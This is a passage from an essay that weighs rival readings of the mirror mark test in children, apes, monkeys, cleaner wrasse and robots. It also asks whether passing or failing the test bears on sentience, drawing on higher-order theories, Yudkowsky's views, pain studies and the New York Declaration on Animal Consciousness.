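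A later study, *Young children's use of a delayed video representation*, found that three-year-olds reliably reached for the sticker only after practising with videos that helped them to find a hidden object. Children of two and a half could find the object but not the sticker. The younger children may have a special difficulty with themselves. Or they may do better with the object because they know to look for it, whereas the sticker is a surprise. In Suddendorf's study, almost 88% of the children found a sticker under a cup after watching a recording of somebody hiding it there, although many later missed the sticker in their hair.

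Passing the delayed test is not good evidence of a proper self either, because a creature that treats every picture of itself as a mirror can pass without any idea of its past. Suddendorf suggested that some children ignored the delay, saw something odd on the screen and checked themselves for it. The cleaner wrasses that scraped their throats after seeing a doctored photograph of themselves may have done something similar.

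These experiments therefore don't establish when children acquire a sense of themselves over time. But they do give the bodily reading limited support, since they show that a child can find a mark with a mirror while understanding little about pictures, time or beliefs.

### Is self-awareness a matter of degree?

De Waal thinks self-awareness comes in degrees, and he compares it to an onion that grows layer by layer. In his view every animal has some, because all animals have to keep track of themselves. A monkey that challenges a rival, for example, needs some idea of its own strength. He rejects the assumption, which Gallup's reading encourages, that a few species have a self and the rest do not. He calls this a "Big Bang" theory because it implies that self-awareness appeared out of nowhere in a handful of species. Complex abilities usually evolve in small steps from simpler ones, so he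 expects close relatives to differ by degrees.

Reactions to mirrors vary more than a simple pass or fail suggests. A robin may go on attacking its reflection in a window indefinitely, whereas cats and dogs soon learn to ignore theirs. Monkeys and grey parrots can use a mirror to find things. A macaque's heart rate rises and then falls when it meets a stranger, but falls at once when it sees its own reflection. At the other end of the scale, an orangutan called Suma put lettuce leaves on her head and looked at herself in the mirror. De Waal thinks it would be a mistake to group the robin with the macaque just because both fail the mark test.

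He would replace the single test with a larger set, including some that don't use vision. Macaques can tell a cursor they control from one that moves by itself. Elephants know when their bodies are in the way of a task. Dogs sniff their own urine for longer when somebody has added an unfamiliar smell than they sniff the plain urine or the smell alone. The dog result is the closest to a mark test for smell, although it shows that a dog notices a change in a familiar scent, not that it thinks its body has changed.

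De Waal argues convincingly against a sharp division, but his argument doesn't establish what a pass shows. When he says that all animals need a self-concept, he means something close to Heyes's body concept, which Gallup would agree monkeys have. Gallup could also accept that self-awareness evolved gradually and still insist that apes have crossed a threshold, as water warms gradually and then boils. And if self-awareness includes several abilities, there may be no single ranking of species, since a dog might do better than a chimpanzee with smells and worse with mirrors.

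### Seeing oneself as others do

Gallup, Heyes and de Waal all ask what an animal knows when it recognises itself. Rochat and Zahavi, in *The uncanny mirror*, think this approach misses what it is like to see yourself in a mirror. Drawing on the French philosopher Maurice Merleau-Ponty, they describe the experience as deeply unsettling, because you meet your double. Before there were mirrors, people knew themselves mainly from within. A mirror shows them the outside that others see.

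Rochat (2003) used the same idea to explain why children become uneasy in front of mirrors. He suggested that a child may notice a mismatch between how she represents herself from within and how others see her. He cited as support the work of the anthropologist Edmund Carpenter, who showed mirrors, video recordings and Polaroid photographs to adults of the Biami, an isolated people in Papua New Guinea. The Biami presumably had no experience of mirrors, and their rivers were too murky to give clear reflections. Carpenter reported that they reacted with terror and anguish.

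On this reading, recognising yourself shows a social kind of self-awareness, because you discover that other people can see you. Like Gallup's view, it connects the self with other people, but it does not require the child to use her own mind as a model for theirs. It also makes sense of the toddlers who turn coy and the Kenyan children who froze when they saw a mark on their faces, since a child who has just learned that everybody can see her might well freeze.

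The evidence that unease is essential is weak, however. Carpenter's account is one observer's report, and people who had never seen a photograph might be frightened by the technology itself. De Waal's chimpanzees seem relaxed when they inspect their teeth in his sunglasses. The Biami adults were already full members of a society and surely knew that others could see them, so the mirror could not have taught them that. Rochat and Zahavi's account may describe human self-recognition well, but an animal could probably find a mark on its face without feeling uneasy or being aware that others can see it.

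### What each reading has to say about the cleaner wrasse

In their 2019 paper, Kohda and colleagues set out three possible interpretations of their own result:

1. The wrasse's behaviour is not directed at itself, so it does not pass.
2. The wrasse passes and is therefore self-aware.
3. The wrasse passes, but this does not mean that it is self-aware.

"If a fish can pass the mark test ..." proposes that cleaner wrasse engage in "self-referencing", meaning that they perceive the body in the mirror as their own without having self-awareness or a theory of mind. The paper prefers this explanation because it assumes the least. It also insists that a pass must mean the same thing for a chimpanzee as for a fish, and calls any other policy "taxonomically chauvinistic".

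That principle is too strong. Researchers already interpret similar behaviour differently when they have reason to think that different processes caused it, as with Skinner's pigeons, which pecked at a hidden dot because of their training. Chimpanzees use mirrors to examine their teeth, backs and genitals, while wrasses have mainly shown that they respond to things that look like parasites. This is a better reason to interpret the two species' behaviour differently than a general prejudice against fish would be.

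Gallup has to choose between the first two interpretations. If the fish passes, his theory implies that it has a self-concept and is in a position to understand other minds. Other behaviour gives this some plausibility, because cleaner wrasses are known to deceive tactically, make up with their clients after a conflict, and predict what other individuals will do. But Heyes's objections to the primate evidence apply equally to fish. A cleaner that behaves better when a client is about to leave may just have learned what happens next. Gallup can postpone the choice by demanding replication in other laboratories, but if that succeeds, he will have to accept that the fish has a self-concept or stop treating a pass as evidence of one.

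The bodily reading fits the third interpretation easily. A fish needs to know where its throat is and that the image shows its own throat, but it doesn't need to know anything about its mind. Monkeys are again the difficulty for this reading, since it is hard to believe that a wrasse has a better map of its body than a macaque. Supporters of the reading could say that the wrasse has a stronger motive, because a parasite on its throat matters more to it than a spot of dye does to a monkey.

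De Waal placed the wrasse between a full pass and a complete failure, at about the level of monkeys. Some monkeys use a mirror to groom around a surgical implant in their heads, which they can presumably also feel. He suspected that the fish, too, needed to feel the mark. Later experiments make this less likely but can't rule it out. If a wrasse can pass by sight alone, it does better at this task than an untrained monkey, and ranking animals on a single scale from robins up to apes will be hard to defend.

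Rochat and Zahavi would presumably want to know whether seeing its reflection unsettles the fish. Wrasses new to the mirror do retreat to the far end of the tank after attacking their reflections, but a fish would also retreat from a rival it couldn't beat. Calm scraping isn't evidence that the fish has discovered how it looks to others.

### Evidence that could decide between Gallup and the bodily reading

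Differences within one species would be more informative than comparisons between species, which will not settle the dispute because apes differ from monkeys in so many ways. Only about 40% of chimpanzees pass, so researchers could test whether those that pass understand others better than those that fail. Gallup's view predicts that they will, even after allowing for age, upbringing and general ability. The bodily reading predicts no such difference, though it might predict that chimpanzees that pass are better at planning their movements.

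Such a study would have to be large. If 70% of the chimpanzees that recognise themselves succeeded at a task about other minds, and 40% of those that don't, researchers would need about 40 animals in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The best task would require the animal to draw on its own experience, since Gallup's springboard is supposed to explain that step.

Heyes proposed a suitable design for testing whether chimpanzees have the concept "see". A chimpanzee would try on two pairs of goggles that look the same from outside except for the colour of their rims, and find that it can see through only one pair. It would then choose between advice from two people, each wearing one of the pairs. Because it would never have watched anyone else wear the goggles, it couldn't have learned how people behave in them. Kano and colleagues reported in 2019 that apes used their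 own experience of a barrier in a similar way to anticipate what a person would do. The important question for Gallup's view is whether this ability occurs together with mirror self-recognition.

Training offers a more direct test. Researchers could give a randomly chosen half of a group of monkeys the kind of training that led the Shanghai monkeys to inspect their own bodies in a mirror, and give the others equally demanding training that did not involve their bodies. Both groups would then do the goggles task. If the monkeys that had learned to recognise themselves did better, this would be strong evidence for Gallup's springboard. If they did no better, Gallup could say that they had not really recognised themselves. He would then need a way to tell real self-recognition from the trained kind without relying on the goggles task.

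## Does passing or failing tell us whether a creature is sentient?

The goggles task might show whether monkeys that recognise themselves also understand what others can see, but it would not show whether they feel anything. An animal that passes the mark test could be both sentient and mechanical, though people often ask which of the two it is.

### Why "sentient or mechanical" is a false choice

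In *Can a machine be conscious?*, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2003) defined a machine as any physical system that works by cause and effect. He argued that the word can't just mean something people have built, because a toaster that grew on a tree would be as much a machine as an identical one from a factory. On this definition, people and other animals are machines. Since people feel, some machines feel, and the useful question is which kinds do.

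Physicalists, who think that everything about the mind is physical, have to agree that a creature may have feelings even if we can explain its behaviour without mentioning them. If physicalists are right, a neuroscientist could in principle describe every step in a chimpanzee's brain between seeing the red dye and touching its brow. The description would include cells and chemicals but not feeling, yet the chimpanzee might still feel a great deal. In the same way, a physicist can describe the water in a kettle molecule by molecule without using the word "heat", and the water is still hot. Even dualists, who think that feeling is something over and above the physical, usually accept that it accompanies certain brain processes.

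This limits what we can conclude from robots. Describing the Nao's reach without mentioning feeling doesn't show that the Nao feels nothing, just as the molecular description doesn't show that the water is cold. To use the Nao as a counterexample to the claim that passing requires sentience, we also have to judge that such a simple program feels nothing. Hardly anyone would dispute that, but the judgement is harder for more complicated machines. It depends on a view about what feeling requires, which we can't get from the mark test.

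### Doing and feeling

Harnad separates what a system does from what it feels. He wrote that being conscious is "something I am, not something I do". We can observe what others do, but we can only infer what they feel. Harnad (2016) noted in *Animal sentience* that this "other-minds problem" arises among humans only when somebody cannot speak, as in infancy or under anaesthesia, but arises all the time with other species.

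Harnad thinks that a robot that could do everything a person can do, for a whole lifetime, would probably feel. He thinks we would have no good basis for denying this, because we judge other people by their behaviour too. Brain scans also depend on behaviour, since researchers learned which brain activity goes with pain from what people said and did. Evolution could not select for feelings directly either, because it selects for survival and reproduction, which are things that animals do.

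But Harnad thinks we could never explain why doing any of this comes with feeling. If an engineer built a perfect copy of a heart, nobody would have a reason to ask whether it was really a heart, but we could still ask whether the lifelong robot feels.

Functionalists disagree. They think a state is pain because of its causes and effects. Damage typically causes it, and it makes the creature withdraw, guard the injury and avoid the cause in future. On this view, a robot with a state that has all these causes and effects is in pain, and there is no further question about whether it really is. Functionalists can point out that vitalists once insisted that a complete mechanism might still lack life, and that biologists no longer take this seriously. Harnad suspects that the vitalists were really worried about missing feelings. If so, we can't conclude much about feeling from the fact that they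 were wrong about life.

Both sides should regard the mark test as weak evidence about sentience. Harnad's robot would have to do far more than touch a spot, which is a tiny part of what a person does in a lifetime. A functionalist would ask whether the state that guides the touch plays the role of some feeling, such as pain, and guiding a hand to a sticker is not much like what pain does.

Harnad has also used machines to argue against attributing feelings too freely. In *Monochrome Mary, GPT, and Me*, he argues that plants aren't sentient, partly because robots and software can already do every intelligent thing that plants do. By the same reasoning, if a robot completed the whole mirror task, passing it would be weaker evidence of feeling. But this would remove only one reason for thinking that chimpanzees feel, and not the main one. Chimpanzees also scream when hurt and have brains much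 like ours.

### Yudkowsky on pigs, chickens and newborns

Mirror tests would matter much more if a creature had to model itself in order to feel. Yudkowsky has argued for roughly this requirement since at least 2014, when he took part in a long Facebook debate about pigs. He accepted that pigs have processes like those behind human emotions, but thought they have them "without the reflective self-awareness that creates someone to listen to it". He compared the pig to a simple neural network that adjusts its settings after an error. Nobody imagines someone inside the network feeling the adjustment as pain. In his view, there is probably no listener inside the pig either, although we imagine one.

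In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote about chickens and GPT-3, a language model from 2020, that "they're both unsentient so no worries". The LessWrong user Jemist responded with *I Really Don’t Understand Eliezer Yudkowsky’s Position on Consciousness*, which quotes Yudkowsky's fuller explanation. He thought that if you take a "cognitively reflective, self-modely thing" and add even a very simple learning process, it will feel like something to be the result. He would be "fairies-in-the-garden shocked" to find that newborn babies are sentient. He would still strongly object to hurting one, because the pain might make its later, sentient life worse.

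Jemist objected that brains do many strange things, such as combining the senses and predicting their own input, and that Yudkowsky had not shown why self-modelling in particular should produce feeling. Jemist gave Yudkowsky's theory a probability of about 15%.

Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied with his own reconstruction of Yudkowsky's reasoning. In it, Yudkowsky starts from what people say about consciousness and looks for the mental processes that cause them to say it. Someone who understood those processes could list what an algorithm has to do to be conscious. The list would be long, and Soares described the mirror test as "a decent proxy for at least one item on that list". He added that a creature that met that requirement might also meet a few of the others, especially if it was an animal with a brain organised like ours.

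Soares's claim is hard to check because Yudkowsky had not published the list. It is also modest, because it treats the mirror test as a proxy, not a requirement. An animal could fail the test and still be conscious, just as many infected people have no fever even though fever is a decent proxy for infection. Some critics attack a stronger view. In late 2025, Yudkowsky's remark that chickens have no qualia (felt qualities of experience) started another public dispute. *Eliezer Yudkowsky's View On Consciousness Doesn't Make Any Sense* summarised his view as implying that animals that can't pass a mirror test are not conscious.

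Yudkowsky doesn't seem to regard a pass as sufficient either. *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* (2023), a critical essay, quotes his remark from the Facebook debate that it would not surprise him very much if children developed "inner listeners at age six". Most Western children pass the mark test by age two, so he was open to the possibility that a child could pass for about four years before feeling anything.

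### Higher-order theories of consciousness

*Eliezer Yudkowsky Thinks Chickens (and Babies) Aren't Conscious and I Know Why* (2025) classifies Yudkowsky's view as a higher-order theory and defends its coherence without defending his conclusion. On such theories, a mental state is conscious only if the creature also represents itself as being in that state. Suppose a woman drives home on a familiar road while thinking about work. Her eyes register the bends and she steers around them, but she remembers none of it. A higher-order theorist might say that she saw the bends unconsciously, because she never represented herself as seeing them. Likewise, a state that detects damage and makes an animal pull back would be felt only if the animal represented itself as being in that state.

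The 2025 post compares experience to a refrigerator light. On Yudkowsky's view, experience occurs only when we reflect on it, just as the light comes on only when somebody opens the door, and we then wrongly conclude that it was there all along. Most people assume that experience is there whether or not we reflect on it, like a light that stays on while the door is closed.

The post also uses a distinction that the philosopher Ned Block drew in 1995. Phenomenal consciousness is experience itself, and access consciousness is the availability of information for reasoning, speech and the control of action. According to the post, Yudkowsky thinks that phenomenal consciousness requires access consciousness. This seems to understate what he requires. A hen that sees grain and walks round a fence to reach it arguably has access to what she sees, but she may not reflect on the fact that she is seeing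 it.

A pass does not show that an animal meets the higher-order condition, which requires it to represent its own mental states. To find the mark, the animal has to represent its body and relate that body to an image. Suddendorf told Nautilus that self-recognition might come from a general ability to relate several models of the world, in this case how one looks in the mirror and how one expected to look. An animal could make that comparison without representing itself as seeing or expecting anything.

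Some animals that fail the mirror test may give better evidence of meeting the higher-order condition than a pass would. In 2001 Robert Hampton reported that rhesus monkeys could decline a memory test, and that they did better on tests they chose to take than on tests he forced them to take. They seemed to know whether they remembered. Critics can reply that a weak memory might trigger the choice to decline without the monkey representing the memory. Still, someone who accepts a higher-order theory should give this experiment more weight than rhesus monkeys' failure on the mirror test.

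A standard objection to higher-order theories is that they would deny consciousness to babies and most animals. Defenders of these theories often answer that the higher-order state can be very simple. If they are right, many creatures that fail the mark test could have such a state. If the state must be sophisticated enough to exclude monkeys, touching a mark probably doesn't show that an animal has it.

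### What would a solid pass still lack?

In the comments on Jemist's post, a reader asked Soares whether solidly passing the mirror test would be almost enough for consciousness. The reader wrote that the animal has a visual representation of itself and attributes its perception of the mark to that representation, and asked what else it would need.

Soares did not name anything from the list. Speaking again for Yudkowsky, he replied that such claims are "not even wrong" until someone explains why people insist that they are conscious. He advised the reader to think less about how consciousness must behave and more about why philosophers invent puzzles about it. This is reasonable advice for building a theory, but it leaves open how much evidence of sentience a pass provides now.

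An animal that touches the mark shows only that it attributes a mark to itself. To show that it is conscious according to higher-order theories, it would have to attribute a perception to itself. It could think "there is a mark on my brow", which is a thought about its skin, without thinking "I am seeing a mark", which is a thought about its mind. Even if it did think "I am seeing a mark", that would show only that it had one conscious visual state, and would leave open whether it could suffer.

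### Pain in babies and in animals that fail

Doctors have underestimated babies' feelings before. In the 1980s surgeons in Britain and America still commonly operated on newborns without anaesthetic. Jill Lawson, whose baby son had such an operation and died, campaigned to end the practice. In 1987 Kanwaljeet Anand and colleagues reported that premature babies who received a strong painkiller during heart surgery had smaller hormonal stress responses and fewer complications than babies who did not. Adults, who do feel pain, respond to the drug in a similar way. Yudkowsky could say that stress hormones rise whether or not anyone feels the pain, but the babies' inability to recognise themselves in a mirror gives us no reason to interpret their response differently from that of adults.

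There is similar evidence for animals. The 2023 essay summarises two scientific reviews. In one, Jaak Panksepp compared emotional behaviour in humans and other mammals with the brain regions that produce it. These regions are ancient, and stimulating them electrically in people produces emotions. Animals also seek out many of the drugs to which people become addicted. In the other review, Seth, Baars and Edelman identified features of brain activity that accompany consciousness in people:

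- fast, irregular, low-amplitude activity, which deep anaesthesia and coma disrupt
- the involvement of circuits between the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain
- activity that spreads widely through the brain

All of these occur in mammals generally, and most mammals that researchers have tested fail the mark test.

The evidence that birds are sentient is also good. Roosters failed a mark test in 2023, but chickens seem to want relief from pain. In 2000 Danbury and colleagues offered broiler chickens two kinds of feed, one containing a painkiller. Lame birds ate more of the drugged feed than healthy birds, and the lamer they were, the more of it they ate. This is better evidence about whether chickens can suffer than their behaviour towards a mirror.

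A less confident version of Yudkowsky's position is compatible with some of this. Rob Bensinger's *Quick general thoughts on suffering and consciousness* (2021) describes consciousness as a complicated mechanism that nobody yet knows how to build. Engineers do know how to build something that detects damage and learns to avoid it, so Bensinger thought it would be surprising if consciousness had evolved for that purpose. He was uncertain about both chickens and GPT-3. In the same exchange, Eli Tyre argued that if chickens are conscious at all, pain should be one of the first things they are conscious of. Bensinger said he would probably bet the same way, though without much confidence.

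Bensinger is right that withdrawal from damage is weak evidence by itself, since very simple organisms do it. Choosing medicated feed is harder to dismiss, because the bird has to learn what the feed does and act on it later, though a critic can still say that a machine could learn this too. The brain evidence is limited because adults have these brain features and a reflective self-model at the same time, so we cannot tell from studies of alert adults which of the two produces feeling. To separate them, we would need cases in which an adult's self-awareness fades but the rest of the brain stays active.

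### Vivid experience with little self-awareness

In the Facebook debate, the philosopher David Pearce gave panic and nightmares as examples. People in blind panic seem to lose the capacity to reflect on themselves, yet panic is among the worst experiences anyone can have. Nightmares are also intense, though the dreamer rarely thinks about her own state. If feeling required self-reflection, it should weaken in such moments.

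Yudkowsky partly accepted this consequence. He said he was not sure that people in sufficiently unreflective states are conscious. He also took seriously the possibility that he is conscious only when he wonders whether he is, though he thought it was probably false. Pearce also cited autistic people's supposed difficulty in modelling themselves, but this is a poor example, because autistic children reportedly begin to inspect themselves in mirrors at the usual age.

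Some meditators describe similar cases. During the dispute in late 2025, two of them compared sudden episodes in which their ordinary sense of being a separate self had weakened. Both remembered their vision becoming wider or sharper rather than fading. Another person replied by describing waking up and realising that they had been thinking for several minutes without any awareness of themselves. Martin (2020) studied 319 people who reported lasting changes in how they experienced themselves and the world.

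All of these reports come from memory. As the refrigerator analogy suggests, somebody who looks back on a panic is reflecting on it now, and may wrongly conclude that she felt it then. We can't rule this out, but the explanation is strained for states that people work hard to escape while they are in them. A higher-order theorist could more plausibly reply that losing the sense of being a person with a life story doesn't mean losing every representation of one's own states, and that some simple, automatic self-monitoring may continue throughout a panic or a dream.

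The reply makes the theory somewhat less interesting as an account of animals, though. If monitoring that survives blind panic is enough for feeling, pigs and chickens may well have it. A person in a panic would also ignore a spot of rouge on her nose, and that would not show that she felt nothing.

### How far should a result change an estimate?

We can update the odds that a species feels in the same way as the robot updated its odds from matching movements. Here, the update depends on how much likelier a result is if the species feels than if it doesn't.

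Suppose we initially think there is a 50% chance that an unfamiliar species is sentient. A theory that connects sentience with a reflective self-model might lead us to expect 60% of sentient species and 10% of non-sentient ones to pass the mirror test. A pass is then six times as likely if the species is sentient, which raises the probability of sentience to 86%. A failure is 0.4/0.9 = 0.44 times as likely if the species is sentient, which lowers the probability to 31%.

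If sentience doesn't require a self-model, we might expect 10% of sentient species to pass and 5% of non-sentient ones, since passing takes a fairly capable brain and capable brains may be more likely to be sentient. A pass would then double the odds that a species is sentient, but a failure would hardly change them. The third row of the table is for a robot whose designers kept working until it passed. We give it a 50% starting probability of sentience only for comparison.

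| Assumption | Pass rate if it feels | Pass rate if it doesn't | Probability of feeling after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling requires a reflective self-model | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |
| Feeling requires no self-model | 10% | 5% | 67% | 49% |
| Robot built to pass | 95% | 95% | 50% | 50% |

These pass rates are invented, but they show why people who disagree about theories also disagree about the test. They also show that a failure matters little to somebody who is unsure. If we give the self-model theory Jemist's 15% and the other theory the remaining 85%, and start with a 50% probability of feeling under each, a failure lowers the overall probability only to about 47%. In practice, a failure should lower the probability even less, because animals also fail when they don't care about the mark or can't reach it.

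Starting at 50% on both theories is also artificial. Someone convinced that feeling requires sophisticated reflection would doubt that a chicken feels before anyone showed it a mirror. Yudkowsky's confidence about chickens seems to come mostly from his theory, and a mirror test would add little to it.

One chimpanzee's pass is also evidence about all chimpanzees, because they have the same kind of brain. Many chimpanzees failed the test, but nobody seriously suggests that they feel less than the ones that passed. If each failure showed a lack of sentience, some chimpanzees would feel and others wouldn't, and nothing else about their behaviour suggests such a division.

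### The same pass in a fish and in a robot

Passing the mirror test is better evidence of sentience in a wrasse than in a robot. Nobody designed the wrasse to find spots in mirrors, so its success suggests that it has more general abilities, and in animals those abilities may go together with feeling. Designers can make a robot behave the same way without anything else that accompanies the behaviour in animals. The wrasse also shares ancestors with us, and its nervous system has much in common with ours. Soares's remark that a pass might indicate other items on the list, especially in animals built like us, depends on such similarities.

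Experiments on pain are better evidence that fish feel than the wrasse's passing the mirror test. In 2003 Lynne Sneddon and colleagues injected acid into the lips of trout. The fish rubbed their lips on the gravel and took longer to start eating again, and morphine reduced the rubbing. In the wrasse experiments, deep injections made the fish scrape even without a mirror, and this control is arguably more relevant to pain than the passes are. Scraping could be a reflex, so the effect of painkillers matters.

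How much we can learn from a robot passing the mirror test depends on our theory of consciousness. *Only what is alive can be conscious* (2026) discusses the neuroscientist Anil Seth's view that consciousness is inseparable from biological life. If he is right, no mirror test could show that a robot feels anything, although a fish's pass might still be informative. A functionalist would not rule the robot out, but would learn more from its design than from its behaviour. If engineers found that a robot had come to represent its own internal states without anyone building this in, a higher-order theorist should take that seriously as possible evidence of consciousness, whether or not the robot passed the test.

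Language models are an extreme case of this problem. A system trained on human writing can reproduce the signs by which we recognise feeling, because people have described those signs so often. The philosopher Jonathan Birch calls this the "gaming problem". A model would be about as likely to say that it recognises itself and feels uneasy whether or not it felt anything. Its training doesn't show that it feels nothing, but does leave its words with little value as evidence.

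### How researchers use the test now

Consciousness researchers rarely treat the mirror test as decisive. In April 2024 a group of them published the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness. *An emerging new picture of animal consciousness* (2024) quotes its three points and reports that 88 researchers had signed it by then. The signatories find "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in other mammals and in birds, and at least a "realistic possibility" of it in all vertebrates and many invertebrates, including insects, octopuses and crabs. They consider it irresponsible to ignore that possibility in decisions that affect the animal.

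Most mammals and birds have never passed the mark test, so the Declaration's signatories evidently don't think feeling requires a pass. They do think a pass can count in an animal's favour. A background note to the Declaration lists the wrasse's success among recent findings, together with signs of pain in octopuses and play in bees. Birch (2025), in *Why is animal consciousness controversial?*, cites the Declaration as a sign that scientists are moving closer to what most pet owners already believed. However, the Declaration shows only what its signatories think, and people who doubted its claims had no reason to sign.

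Luke Muehlhauser took a similar approach in a 2017 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He wanted to work out which creatures' interests might matter morally, but he thought no theory of consciousness was well enough supported to settle the question. He therefore compared species on many features of brains and behaviour that might indicate consciousness. On this approach, self-recognition is at most one indicator among many.

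Frameworks that focus on pain may omit the mirror test. In 2021 Birch and colleagues reviewed the evidence of sentience in octopuses, crabs and their relatives for the British government. They used eight criteria, including whether the animal has receptors for harmful stimuli, whether painkillers change its response to injury, and whether it weighs a threat against a reward. None concerns self-recognition. This makes sense for a government deciding how to protect animals, since an animal can need protection from pain even if it can't recognise itself.

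Researchers who study AI mostly start from theories of consciousness. *AI and Consciousness* (2026), by the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, describes a 2023 report in which a team of philosophers, psychologists and computer scientists found no obvious technological barrier to building a conscious AI system, according to a wide range of mainstream theories. The team looked for features of a system's internal design that are important under those theories. The research organisation Rethink Priorities has since built a Digital Consciousness Model, which combines the evidence under several "stances", or general views of what consciousness is. *Summarizing the evidence on AI and chicken consciousness* reports that the stances most favourable to 2024 language models are the least favourable to chickens, and vice versa, a disagreement that a single score for both would hide.

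Mirror results still matter in arguments about legal rights. Nautilus reported that campaigners seeking legal personhood for some animals rely on evidence that chimpanzees, elephants and dolphins are self-aware, and can therefore think about their own suffering as well as suffer. Passing the mirror test may be relevant to that claim, but it doesn't directly show that an animal thinks about its pain. Rowlands (2016) argued in *Are animals persons?* that personhood is usually restricted to humans, and perhaps a few apes and cetaceans, because of a mistaken conception of self-awareness, and that many more animals are persons. The case for sparing an animal pain requires only that the animal can feel, whether or not it is a person.
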